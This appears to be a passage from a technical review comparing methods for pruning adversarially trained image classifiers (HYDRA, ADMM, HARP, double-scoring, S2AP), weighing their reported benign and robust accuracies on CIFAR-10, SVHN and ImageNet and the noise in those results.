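A large weight passes on more of both the signal and the perturbation, so it is worth keeping only if its input is large compared with the change the attacker can make. Even without an attacker, learned scores can rank weights differently than magnitude does. If the first input were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the smaller weight would already be the better one to keep at ε = 0, with 1.05 against 1.0.

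The example shows which mask the objective favors, but the search may not find it. PGD attacks the current subnetwork, and shifting an input that feeds only a dropped weight does not change that subnetwork's loss. While the neuron keeps the first weight, the update credits that weight with 0.20 and the dropped second weight with its full 1.05. After a swap, it credits the second weight with 0.70 and the dropped first weight with 1.2, so the search could swap them back. In an image classifier, almost every pixel feeds some surviving weight, and the attack perturbs nearly all pixels. But the attack still targets the surviving weights, so the update will tend to overrate the dropped ones.

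Sehwag and colleagues compared the weights that each method kept at 99% pruning. Their search dropped some of the largest weights and kept some smaller ones, as in the example, though it still removed most of the very smallest. This fits the idea that robustness favours some smaller weights, but they show these distributions only for robust losses. A benign search might make similar swaps, because the size of the input matters too.

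### Results with adversarial training

The main experiments use a training recipe that adds 500,000 images, labeled by another network, to CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts at ε = 8/255. AutoAttack lowered the results for dense and pruned networks by similar amounts. The dense VGG16 had a benign accuracy of 82.7% and a robust accuracy of 51.9%. The table lists benign accuracy, then robust accuracy, after pruning and fine-tuning.

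| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | 90% pruned | 95% pruned | 99% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| Magnitude pruning | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| Learned scores, random start | about 75 / 45 | about 73 / 42 | about 66 / 36.5 |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |

The magnitude-pruned networks also had adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning, so the difference in accuracy comes from the mask. At 90% pruning, the mask makes little difference. At 99%, HYDRA's network is 10 points more accurate on benign images and 7.6 points more accurate under attack. Even before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 66.8% on benign images and 35.8% under attack, both higher than magnitude pruning reached after 100 epochs of fine-tuning.

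Sehwag and colleagues write that random starting scores do worse than training from scratch, and that the search brings negligible gains without their initialisation. Their results support this at 90% pruning but not at 99%, where a random start does far better than training from scratch and beats magnitude pruning by more than two points on both measures. The search is therefore useful at extreme pruning ratios even without their initialisation, which adds roughly another five points of robust accuracy.

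HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning also grows with the pruning ratio on the other networks. WRN-28-4, a wide residual network with 6.1 million weights, had 85.6% benign and 57.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 before pruning. At 99% pruning, these fell to 75.6% and 47.3% with HYDRA, and to 66.6% and 36.1% with magnitude pruning. Across both networks and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the house-number photographs of SVHN, HYDRA's average gain in robust accuracy was 1.9 percentage points at 90% pruning, 4.2 at 95% and 10.9 at 99%. On SVHN, WRN-28-4 with 90% of its weights removed had higher robust accuracy than the dense network, at 62.8% against 60.1%.

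HYDRA's gains over magnitude pruning were smaller on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 and ε = 4/255, the dense network reached 60.2% clean accuracy and 32.0% robust accuracy. At 95% pruning, HYDRA reached 47.1% and 21.4%, and magnitude pruning 45.0% and 19.6%. At 99% pruning, HYDRA reached 31.5% and 13.0%, and magnitude pruning 24.8% and 9.8%. Pruning by magnitude in 20 small steps did not close the gap, with robust accuracy of 19.9% at 95% pruning and 8.4% at 99%. At 99% pruning, even HYDRA kept only about 41% of the dense network's robust accuracy.

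Structured pruning was even harder. When half of VGG16's filters were removed, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 38.0% with HYDRA and 34.7% with magnitude pruning. When 90% were removed, both accuracies were below 17%.

#### The cost of the search

HYDRA adds 20 epochs to 200 epochs of training, so it takes about 1.1 times as much computation as magnitude pruning with the same training. Sehwag and colleagues also tested how much of the search is necessary, using VGG16 at 99% pruning. Five epochs improved robust accuracy substantially, and further epochs, up to 100, added less and less. The amount of data mattered more than the number of epochs. Scores trained on a small number of images hardly improved on magnitude pruning, presumably because the resulting mask suits only those images. The gains began at around 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set.

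#### Comparison with ADMM

One-step magnitude pruning is a weak baseline, and a reviewer argued that the main comparison should be with ADMM, which Ye and colleagues had used to prune during adversarial training. Sehwag and colleagues ran this comparison with the same adversarial training and pre-trained VGG16 as Ye and colleagues. HYDRA beat ADMM in robust accuracy by 0.7 points at 90% pruning, 1.1 at 95% and 3.8 at 99%. At 99%, HYDRA reached 59.9% benign and 37.9% robust accuracy, compared with 55.2% and 34.1% for ADMM. The ADMM pipeline needed 100 pruning epochs and took 1.36 times as long overall as HYDRA.

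On five further networks at 99% pruning, HYDRA's robust accuracy was 2.9 to 6.3 points higher than ADMM's. On a sixth, MobileNet-v2, which was already designed to be small, ADMM's classifier performed at the 10% chance level, while HYDRA's reached 39.7% and 26.4%.

These results have no error bars. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) repeated the comparison with error bars and with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with PGD-based adversarial training and 99% of a ResNet-18 removed, HYDRA scored 75.5 ± 2.0% benign and 40.9 ± 0.6% robust accuracy, and ADMM scored 71.4 ± 0.4% and 37.6 ± 0.3%. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where Sehwag and colleagues had compared HYDRA only with magnitude pruning. At 90% pruning, HYDRA had 19.9% robust accuracy and ADMM had 11.0%. HYDRA's advantage over ADMM at high pruning ratios therefore persists under a stronger attack. Differences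 of about a point, such as those at 90% and 95% pruning on VGG16, could be noise.

Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, report the robustness of HYDRA's networks before fine-tuning, again under AutoAttack, which helps to separate the effect of the mask from that of the later training. For a ResNet-18 at 99% pruning on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 35.2% before fine-tuning and 36.1% after it. At 95% pruning, it fell from 45.6% to 43.0%. For VGG16 at 99% pruning, it rose from 20.5% to 33.2%. At 99% pruning, the mask alone can therefore account for nearly all of the ResNet-18's final robustness, but much less of the VGG16's.

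### Does robust accuracy merely follow benign accuracy?

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper by Sehwag and colleagues, doubted that HYDRA improves robustness as such, because networks with higher benign accuracy also had higher robust accuracy. Perhaps any method that compresses a network well will preserve its robustness, and the adversarial loss in the mask step contributes nothing special. After the authors replied, the reviewer raised the score but still asked them to separate the effect of the pruning algorithm from that of the loss. Two other reviewers called the work incremental because it combines edge-popup with a robust loss, though one of them found the results convincing.

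Some of the correlation between benign and robust accuracy follows from how they are defined. An attack automatically succeeds on an image the network already misclassifies, so robust accuracy can never exceed benign accuracy. A fairer measure is the ratio of robust to benign accuracy, which is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. If robustness only followed benign accuracy, this ratio would be about the same for both methods.

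| 99% pruned | HYDRA, benign / robust | Ratio | Magnitude, benign / robust | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 73.2 / 41.7 | 0.57 | 63.2 / 34.1 | 0.54 |
| WRN-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 75.6 / 47.3 | 0.63 | 66.6 / 36.1 | 0.54 |
| VGG16, SVHN | 84.3 / 46.8 | 0.56 | 50.4 / 29.0 | 0.58 |
| WRN-28-4, SVHN | 82.2 / 52.4 | 0.64 | 82.8 / 45.3 | 0.55 |

For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the objection is mostly right. If HYDRA's network had matched the magnitude-pruned network's ratio, its robust accuracy would have been 39.5%. So 5.4 points of the 7.6-point gain come with the higher benign accuracy, and the other 2.2 are additional. For WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 4.9 points that come with higher benign accuracy and 6.3 additional points. WRN-28-4 on SVHN is a clear counterexample, because HYDRA's network is slightly less accurate on benign images but 7.1 points more accurate under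 attack.

Magnitude pruning has the better ratio for VGG16 on SVHN, but this ratio is misleading. A network that gives the same answer for every image has equal benign and robust accuracy, and therefore a perfect ratio of 1. The magnitude-pruned VGG16 is much closer to this state than the dense network, with a benign accuracy of 50.4% compared with 90.5%.

The comparison with ADMM gives the objection more support. On the five further networks that both methods pruned successfully, both have ratios between 0.60 and 0.64, and ADMM's is higher on three. HYDRA's extra robustness over ADMM in these experiments is about what its extra benign accuracy would predict. But ADMM also prunes with an adversarial loss, so this result suggests that two methods using such a loss preserve a similar share of robustness, not that the loss is irrelevant.

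Zhao and Wressnegger found that HYDRA and ADMM did differ when pruning networks trained with MART, a form of adversarial training with an extra penalty term. At 99% pruning, HYDRA's ResNet-18 had lower benign accuracy than ADMM's (72.9% versus 74.1%) but higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack (42.1% versus 36.7%). VGG16 showed the same pattern, with benign accuracy of 64.7% versus 66.2% and robust accuracy of 36.5% versus 29.5%.

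Within a single method, heavier pruning can also lower robust accuracy while barely changing benign accuracy, so measuring only benign accuracy can miss the harm. When Piras and colleagues raised HYDRA's pruning ratio on a ResNet-18 from 80% to 99%, benign accuracy fell only from 80.7% to 80.5%, while robust accuracy fell from 47.6% to 36.1%.

The balance between a pruned network's accuracy on benign and perturbed images also depends on details of training. Zhao and Wressnegger ran HYDRA on a ResNet-18 at 99% pruning with TRADES, another form of adversarial training with an added penalty, and obtained 75.1% benign and 42.0% robust accuracy. Piras and colleagues used the same method, network, pruning ratio and kind of loss, and obtained 80.5% and 36.1%. Their benign accuracy was more than five points higher and their robust accuracy more than five points lower, differences about as large as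 those often found between HYDRA and its rivals. Comparisons between separate papers therefore provide little evidence about how a pruning method affects this balance.

Learned scores have an advantage even without an attacker. Using only benign training, Sehwag and colleagues removed 99% of a VGG16's weights and kept 90.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.1% for magnitude pruning. For WRN-28-4, the accuracies were 91.2% and 89.2%. The gaps were smaller at 95% pruning. The objection is therefore partly right, because some of HYDRA's gain is a general benefit of fitting the mask to data. But that benefit cannot explain networks with equal or lower benign accuracy and much higher robust accuracy.

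### Does the mask step need adversarial examples?

Adversarial examples take a lot of compute to generate, because every PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. If masks learned with a benign loss were just as good, step 3 could skip adversarial examples. The most direct test would be to take one adversarially trained network, learn one mask with a benign loss and another with an adversarial loss, and fine-tune both subnetworks adversarially. Sehwag and colleagues do not report this experiment, which is also the one needed to answer their reviewer.

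Sehwag and colleagues used a benign loss to search an adversarially trained VGG16 for a subnetwork with half the weights. The full network had 82.7% benign accuracy, and the subnetwork reached 94.1% without fine-tuning. They don't report the subnetwork's robust accuracy, but its benign accuracy is close to the 95.0% of a network with benign training, so the mask probably gave up much of the robustness. They also found the reverse, fairly robust subnetworks inside a network trained only on benign images. The loss used to choose the mask clearly changes how the subnetwork performs before fine-tuning, but these results don't show whether adversarial fine-tuning would restore the robustness lost with a benign mask.

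Benign and robust masks could be similar, but the evidence is slight. *Two is Better than One* (2025) compares importance scores in a simple convolutional network after training on clean images, on adversarial images and on both. The scores from clean and adversarial training differed considerably, while those from training on both resembled the clean ones more closely. The experiment covers one small network and changes the weights along with the data, so it is weak evidence about what happens when HYDRA changes the loss on fixed weights.

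Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, tried to remove adversarial examples from both pruning and fine-tuning. They kept the dense robust network as a teacher, and trained the pruned network to reproduce its outputs on benign images. The loss is

λ·τ²·E[KL(h(x), T(x))] + λ₁ Σ HSIC(X, Z_l) − λ₂ Σ HSIC(Y, Z_l)

Here T(x) and h(x) are the class probabilities from the teacher and the pruned network. Both networks divide their outputs by τ = 30 before computing these probabilities, so the smaller differences between classes count for more. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. HSIC measures the statistical dependence between two variables, and Z_l stands for the signals in layer l. The second term penalizes preserving unnecessary detail about the image X, which may include a perturbation, and the third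 encourages preserving information about the label Y. The constants λ, λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

The method has no learned scores. It uses ADMM and keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes, so its results are a test of the loss. On CIFAR-10, Jian and colleagues removed three quarters of the weights of an adversarially trained Wide ResNet. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 52.6% to 49.0%, and benign accuracy stayed at about 88%. Most of the robustness that remained came from copying the teacher, since robust accuracy was still 48.3% without the two HSIC terms. When ordinary cross-entropy on the labels was used instead, benign accuracy rose to 93.6% and robust accuracy fell to zero.

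When they gave HYDRA only benign images, it failed in the same way. On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, its network had 79.6% benign accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The fine-tuning apparently used only benign images too, so this result does not show that the mask step needs adversarial examples. Sehwag and colleagues found in 2019 that benign fine-tuning can destroy robustness whatever the mask.

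The failure seems to come from training on the labels, not simply from the lack of perturbed images. When Jian and colleagues added the label loss back to their own method on CIFAR-100 with a weight of 0.01, robust accuracy fell from 26.4% to 25.3%. With a weight of 1, it fell to 0.08%, while benign accuracy rose from 60.9% to 78.7%. Training on the labels of benign images favours any change that improves benign accuracy, even if it reduces robustness. Matching the teacher's outputs discourages such changes because they move the pruned network away from the robust one.

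So pruning can preserve robustness without new adversarial examples if the teacher has already been adversarially trained. These experiments don't test whether the same loss would train good importance scores. Adding some adversarial examples also helped, especially at higher pruning ratios. When Jian and colleagues replaced 20% of the benign images with perturbed ones, their method's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 49.0% to 51.1% with a quarter of the weights left, and from 43.3% to 48.4% with a sixteenth left.

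HYDRA, with the same 20% of perturbed images, scored 48.1% and 47.7% at these two sizes. It was at a disadvantage because it used the TRADES loss on a network trained with a different adversarial method. Even so, its deficit shrank from 3.0 points to 0.7 as the network became smaller. The experiments stop at about 94% pruning, below the 99% where learned scores had their largest advantage over magnitude.

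## How many weights each layer keeps, and how stable the choice is

Choosing a mask means deciding how many weights each layer keeps and which ones. HYDRA learns only which weights to keep. It prunes the same fraction of every layer, so training cannot keep more weights in one layer by removing more from another.

### Why an equal share is a restriction

The first layer of a VGG16 has 1,728 weights, 27 for each of its 64 filters, while its largest convolutional layers have about 2.4 million each. At 99% pruning, keeping the same fraction of weights in every layer leaves the first layer with 17, so at least 47 of its filters receive nothing from the image. At 99.9%, the first layer keeps two weights. The largest layers still keep about 2,400 each, but all the information they receive about the image has to pass through those two weights.

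Pruning criteria that don't fix how many weights each layer keeps remove a larger share from some layers than from others. *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) compares several such criteria, and all of them removed a much smaller share of the weights in the input and output layers than in the other layers. The suggested reason is that these layers are vital for the flow of information, but the mechanism remains unclear.

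Ranking all the scores in one list would let the share of weights kept vary between layers, but scores in different layers are not on the same scale. HYDRA's starting scores shrink as the number of inputs to a neuron grows, so a single list would keep a larger share of the weights in layers whose neurons have few inputs. Trying every combination of shares is impractical. Christopherson and colleagues count over 18 million combinations for a three-layer network with only 950 weights.

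### HARP: learning the layer shares

Zhao and Wressnegger train the shares together with the scores. In their method, HARP, each layer l has one extra trainable number r_l, which sets the layer's density:

d_l = d_min + (1 − d_min)·σ(r_l)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and d_min is a tenth of the target density d for the whole network, so no layer can disappear. HARP keeps the weights with the highest scores in each layer, up to the share d_l, and minimises

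E[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ⊙m, x + δ, y)] + λ·max(K/(d·N) − 1, 0)

where K is the number of weights kept and N is the total. The first term is HYDRA's adversarial loss. The second penalises a network that is still too large. If the target is 1%, a network with 10% of its weights has a penalty of 9λ, and one with 2% has a penalty of λ. At the target the penalty is zero, so nothing encourages further pruning.

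The numbers r_l also need a straight-through estimator, because a small change in density alters few mask entries or none. HARP combines the gradients for all the mask entries in a layer into one number and multiplies it by the slope of the sigmoid. The result is a rough estimate, because a small rise in density adds only the weights just below the cut-off, while the combined gradient covers the whole layer.

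In Zhao and Wressnegger's CIFAR-10 example, training starts with 10% of the weights in every layer and a small λ, so the search favours robustness at first. Then λ rises in steps until the network reaches its target size. For a VGG16 at 99% pruning, this happened at λ = 0.11, and the remaining epochs improved robustness under that penalty. At 99.9% pruning, steps of 0.01 worked well, but with steps of 0.001 the network never reached its target size. Starting from other layer densities changed the final accuracies by less than one percentage point.

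HARP and HYDRA use the same starting scores and the same number of epochs. The table gives benign accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-based adversarial training.

| | Dense | HYDRA, 99% pruned | HARP, 99% pruned | HYDRA, 99.9% pruned | HARP, 99.9% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.9 / 45.3 | 75.5 / 40.9 | 80.1 / 45.6 | 34.6 / 24.0 | 63.8 / 34.3 |
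| VGG16 | 79.7 / 42.1 | 67.3 / 36.2 | 78.2 / 42.5 | 23.4 / 19.7 | 59.4 / 32.2 |

At 99% pruning, HARP's networks are about as robust as the dense ones. The gains are smaller on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 at 99% pruning had 11.2% robust accuracy with HARP and 10.1% with HYDRA, while the dense network had 28.8%.

On SVHN with ResNet-18, the ranking of HARP and HYDRA depends on the attack. With TRADES training and 99% pruning, HARP's network scored 57.8% under a 10-step PGD attack and HYDRA's scored 49.1%. Under AutoAttack, HARP's score fell to 36.4% and HYDRA's fell only to 40.7%. PGD, the weaker attack, gave the wrong order, which is a reason for caution about the results below that use PGD alone.

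### What fixed allocations add to HYDRA and ADMM

Simpler rules can also set the layer shares. ERK, short for Erdős–Rényi kernel, comes from work by Evci and colleagues on sparse training. It keeps a number of weights in each convolutional layer proportional to

(input channels) + (output channels) + (kernel width) + (kernel height)

For VGG16's first layer this sum is 3 + 64 + 3 + 3 = 73, and for its largest convolutional layers it is 1,030. Each of the largest layers therefore keeps about 14 times as many weights as the first layer but starts with 1,365 times as many, so the first layer ends up nearly 100 times as dense.

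LAMP, from *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020), uses the trained weights to decide how many each layer keeps. It scores each weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squares of all weights in the layer that are at least as large, then ranks the scores across the whole network. A layer with weights 3, 2 and 1 gets scores of 1, 4/13 and 1/14. The largest weight in any layer always scores 1, so LAMP cannot remove a layer's last weight while another layer still has more than one. The paper conjectures that keeping similar numbers of connections in each layer may help a sparse network memorise as much as possible.

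Zhao and Wressnegger used these shares in HYDRA and in the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues, which otherwise prune every layer at the same rate. The table shows benign accuracy, then robust accuracy under 10-step PGD, at 99% pruning on CIFAR-10.

| | Equal shares | ERK | LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ADMM | 71.4 / 42.3 | 80.4 / 48.4 | 80.6 / 48.3 |
| ResNet-18, HYDRA | 75.5 / 45.8 | 79.1 / 49.2 | 80.2 / 50.1 |
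| VGG16, ADMM | 62.3 / 37.5 | 70.3 / 43.3 | 74.4 / 46.4 |
| VGG16, HYDRA | 67.3 / 41.5 | 72.2 / 45.1 | 76.8 / 48.0 |

HYDRA with LAMP's shares almost matches HARP, which scored 80.3 / 50.4 on ResNet-18 and 78.6 / 48.7 on VGG16. Replacing equal shares with LAMP's also shrinks HYDRA's lead over ADMM in robust accuracy, from 3.5 points to 1.8 on ResNet-18 and from 3.9 to 1.6 on VGG16. About half of HYDRA's advantage over ADMM in these experiments therefore depends on using equal shares, which suit neither method.

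The effect is largest at 99.9% pruning, where LAMP raised the benign accuracy of HYDRA's VGG16 from 23.4% to 57.9% and its robust accuracy from 20.6% to 36.0%. LAMP also improved BCS-P, a method by Özdenizci and Legenstein that trains a sparse network from the start. On its own, BCS-P kept nearly the same share of weights in every layer, which left two weights in VGG16's first layer, and the network performed at the 10% chance level. Starting from LAMP's shares, it reached 43.8% benign and 30.3% robust accuracy.

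On ImageNet, both rules lowered HYDRA's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 90% pruning, from 19.8% to 17.4% with ERK and to 17.0% with LAMP. HARP, which kept more weights in the early layers and the last one, reached 22.6%. So unequal shares don't always help, and a rule that works on small images may fail on larger ones. Learning the shares avoids this problem, at least on the networks that Zhao and Wressnegger tried.

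### How much of the gain is allocation alone

To separate the two decisions, Zhao and Wressnegger first trained only the share of weights each layer keeps, with the scores fixed at their starting values. They then trained only the scores, with every layer keeping the same share of its weights. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 10-step PGD.

| | Shares only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
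| ResNet-18, 99% pruned | 46.6 | 43.7 | 50.4 |
| VGG16, 99% pruned | 46.7 | 39.8 | 48.7 |
| ResNet-18, 99.9% pruned | 27.5 | 35.9 | 39.4 |
| VGG16, 99.9% pruned | 28.0 | 34.0 | 37.4 |

The share of weights each layer keeps matters more than the importance scores at 99% pruning, but the scores matter more at 99.9%. The table includes only the PGD-trained networks because the published TRADES and MART results for ResNet-18 are identical at both pruning ratios, which looks like a copying error.

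The scores-only version should be nearly the same method as HYDRA, since both learn scores and prune layers equally. At 99% pruning, their results are within about two points. At 99.9%, the scores-only version reached 35.9% on ResNet-18 and HYDRA reached 26.3%, with a similar gap on VGG16. So most of HARP's lead over HYDRA at this ratio appears without learned shares, and must come partly from some other difference in how the two methods train.

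"Shares only" also doesn't test allocation alone, because the fixed scores still rank the weights by magnitude. A stricter test randomly shuffles the mask within each layer. As *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021) explains, unlike random pruning across the whole network, this preserves the layer shares. If the original mask removes 20% of one layer and 30% of the next, the shuffled mask does too.

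In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) ran this test on four image classifiers. They pruned the untrained networks with SNIP, GraSP, magnitude pruning and SynFlow (a method that needs no data), shuffled the masks within each layer, and trained the remaining weights. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, so the useful part of these masks was the fraction of weights they kept in each layer. Shuffling did reduce accuracy when the masks came from magnitude pruning after training. It also reduced accuracy when they applied SNIP and SynFlow later in training.

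The share of weights each layer keeps can affect accuracy even when the weights within each layer are chosen at random. In *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse* (2022), a randomly masked ResNet-18 with 90% of its weights removed reached 92.9% benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 when every layer kept the same share, 94.0% with ERK's shares and 94.3% with SNIP's.

Christopherson and colleagues found that the choice of which weights to keep made almost no difference once those weights were trained, though it mattered greatly while they were fixed. On Fashion-MNIST at 90% pruning, a network with untrained weights was 8.9% accurate with a random mask and 77.7% accurate with an edge-popup mask. After they trained the remaining weights, accuracy was 83.0% with the random mask and 82.9% with the edge-popup mask.

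HYDRA and HARP fall between these cases because they fine-tune the weights but start from trained values. Zhao and Wressnegger do not report a shuffling test for their masks, but the results of Frankle and colleagues suggest that shuffling would reduce accuracy, since the masks select among trained weights. HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning also supports this. Both methods kept the same share of each layer's weights in that comparison, so HYDRA's 7.6-point gain in robust accuracy on a VGG16 at 99% pruning must come from which weights it kept.

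### Double-scoring: letting the layer shares emerge

Edge-popup also needs each layer's density to be set in advance. Christopherson and colleagues try to remove this choice with double-scoring. A layer with N weights gets 2N scores, one for each weight and N extra scores that have no weight attached. The algorithm selects the N scores with the largest absolute values and keeps the weights they belong to. If j of the selected scores belong to weights, the layer's density is j/N.

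A layer might have four weights with scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and four extra scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The top four scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the layer keeps two weights. If training raises the second and third weights' scores to 0.75 and 0.72, they replace the extra score of 0.7 and the layer keeps three weights. Any mask is still possible, because the extra scores can fill the places in the top four that the weights leave.

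The extra scores don't affect the network's output, so they receive no gradient and stay at their random starting values, acting as a fixed threshold for the other scores. Christopherson and colleagues found that explicitly freezing them changed accuracy only from 80.3% to 79.9%, and concluded that the method does not benefit merely from having more trainable parameters. But the extra scores don't train in either version, so the 0.4-point difference is probably noise.

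The method removed 47.6% of the weights in the Fashion-MNIST network when half the places were available. To prune more, Christopherson and colleagues manually set a smaller share of places for the whole network. The resulting pruning ratio was lower than they requested, which makes their main comparison with edge-popup uneven.

| Method | Requested pruning | Achieved pruning | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
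| Edge-popup | 90% | 90.0% | 77.7 ± 0.4% |
| Double-scoring | 90% | 81.3% | 82.7 ± 0.0% |
| Edge-popup | 95% | 95.0% | 60.6 ± 1.0% |
| Double-scoring | 95% | 90.0% | 78.0 ± 0.7% |

When both methods actually remove 90.0% of the weights, double-scoring and edge-popup have nearly the same accuracy, at 78.0% and 77.7%. At a requested pruning ratio of 95%, double-scoring scores 17 points higher, but its network keeps twice as many weights as edge-popup's.

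At a requested sparsity of 95%, double-scoring keeps 5% of the 2N scores in each layer, which is at most 10% of the layer's N weights. The network kept 10.0% of its weights overall, so nearly all the kept scores in every layer must have belonged to real weights. The extra scores therefore no longer made any difference, and double-scoring had become edge-popup with the same fraction of weights kept in each layer.

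On CIFAR-10, Christopherson and colleagues compared double-scoring and edge-popup at the same pruning ratios. At 83.8%, double-scoring reached 46.7 ± 2.2% and edge-popup 46.2 ± 3.2%. At 90.9%, double-scoring reached 41.8 ± 0.5% and edge-popup 42.8 ± 1.0%. They conclude that double-scoring is competitive with edge-popup at a well-chosen density, but not uniformly better.

Double-scoring's main benefit is to reduce the need for tuning. Edge-popup's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST varied from 18.6% to 84.4% across densities between 1% and 80%, but much of this variation reflects the size of the network. All of these experiments measure benign accuracy, so they do not show whether double-scoring would find better layer shares under an adversarial loss.

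### S2AP: training scores against small changes

Even when the share of weights kept in each layer is fixed, the choice of which weights to keep can change from one training run to the next. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) reports 30 training runs that started from the same initial weights but used the data in different orders. Magnitude pruning kept some weights in some runs but removed them in others, which suggests there may be no single best mask.

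Learned scores have a similar problem, because a tiny change can swap two weights whose scores lie close to the cut-off. Piras and colleagues argue that such swaps make the search unstable and the final network less robust. Their method, S2AP, looks for scores whose adversarial loss stays low even after a small worst-case change z:

min over s of max over z of L_adv(θ⊙M(s + z)), with ‖z_l‖ ≤ γ‖s_l‖ in every layer l

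Here M turns scores into a mask, and L_adv is the loss on perturbed images. The constant γ limits the change relative to the size of the layer's scores. It is 0.001 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each update works as follows:

1. Run PGD against the current subnetwork to perturb the images.
2. Take one step that changes the scores in the direction that raises the adversarial loss. This gives z.
3. In any layer where z exceeds the limit, scale it down to γ‖s_l‖.
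4. Compute the gradient with the scores at s + z, but apply the update to the original scores: s ← s − η·∇L_adv(s + z)/‖∇L_adv(s + z)‖, where η is the step size.

At the end of the search, S2AP uses the scores that had the lowest adversarial loss. It can be added to HYDRA, HARP or any other method that learns scores. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it starts after five ordinary epochs of the 20-epoch search. Running it for all 20 would increase the search time on a ResNet-18 from 3.27 to 3.96 hours.

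S2AP also changes the fine-tuning by using adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), an existing technique that trains a network against small worst-case changes to its weights. The table therefore gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack both before and after fine-tuning, at 99% pruning on CIFAR-10.

| | Before fine-tuning, original | Before fine-tuning, S2AP | After fine-tuning, original | After fine-tuning, S2AP |
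|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, HARP | 40.99 ± 1.34 | 41.86 ± 1.19 | 42.24 ± 0.13 | 42.98 ± 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, HYDRA | 35.15 ± 1.48 | 36.74 ± 1.42 | 36.10 ± 1.41 | 37.24 ± 1.20 |
| VGG16, HARP | 24.22 ± 1.52 | 36.41 ± 1.21 | 41.38 ± 0.88 | 42.04 ± 0.36 |
| VGG16, HYDRA | 20.54 ± 1.68 | 29.67 ± 1.49 | 33.24 ± 1.44 | 34.09 ± 1.04 |
| WRN-28-4, HARP | 38.89 ± 1.39 | 39.89 ± 1.22 | 44.68 ± 0.82 | 44.93 ± 0.27 |
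| WRN-28-4, HYDRA | 34.57 ± 1.47 | 36.30 ± 1.34 | 42.28 ± 0.58 | 42.01 ± 0.64 |

#### Are the gains larger than the noise?

After fine-tuning, S2AP changes robust accuracy by −0.3 to +1.1 points at this ratio, but the reported spread between runs is as high as 1.4, so most of these differences would mean little on their own. Across all four pruning ratios on CIFAR-10, however, S2AP had the higher robust accuracy in 23 of 24 comparisons, which would be very unlikely if it made no difference. S2AP probably improves robust accuracy by less than a point on average.

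Some of the improvement may come from tuning. Piras and colleagues tried six values of γ for each combination of network and dataset at 90% pruning, and chose the one with the highest robust accuracy. They do not mention a separate validation set. The original methods had no equivalent setting. Even if all six values were equally good, the best of six noisy results would be about 1.3 standard deviations above average. This concern is greatest at 90% pruning, because the other ratios reuse the γ chosen there.

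On ResNet-18 at 99% pruning, S2AP's masks already had higher robust accuracy before fine-tuning, by 0.9 points for HARP and 1.6 for HYDRA, so the new fine-tuning does not explain the gains there. At 95%, however, S2AP's mask for HARP was 0.6 points worse before fine-tuning and the network was 1.2 points better afterwards, so that improvement probably comes from AWP. On VGG16, fine-tuning reduced the advantage of S2AP's mask for HARP from 12 points to 0.7. Separating the effects of the mask search and the fine-tuning would require fine-tuning the original masks with AWP, which Piras and colleagues do not report. Before fine-tuning, S2AP's masks had higher robust accuracy in 21 of the 24 comparisons, so the mask search seems to help a little by itself.

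The results on SVHN suggest that the reported spreads understate the noise. With the original HYDRA, a WRN-28-4 had 43.0% robust accuracy at 80% pruning, 36.3% at 90%, 44.0% at 95% and 31.2% at 99%, with reported spreads below one point. Removing more weights is unlikely to cause such swings. S2AP lowered robust accuracy by 5.1 points at 95% and raised it by 11.2 at 99%, but neither change is strong evidence of S2AP's effect.

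#### ImageNet and a vision transformer

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 at 99% pruning, S2AP raised robust accuracy from 12.9% to 15.8% for HARP and from 11.4% to 12.7% for HYDRA. Benign accuracy also rose, by 5.5 points for HARP and 1.4 for HYDRA. These gains are larger than the reported spreads, but the robust figures are hard to interpret. Piras and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 36.8% for the dense network supplied by Zhao and Wressnegger, who had measured 28.8% under AutoAttack for a network with the same benign accuracy. The two papers may not have used the same attack or budget.

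Piras and colleagues also pruned a small vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. They used only HYDRA because HARP's learned layer shares don't transfer directly to this architecture. On CIFAR-10, S2AP raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 27.9% at 20% pruning and from 25.3% to 26.3% at 40%. These results have no error bars, and the pruning is far milder than in the other experiments.

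#### Differences between papers and the case for stability

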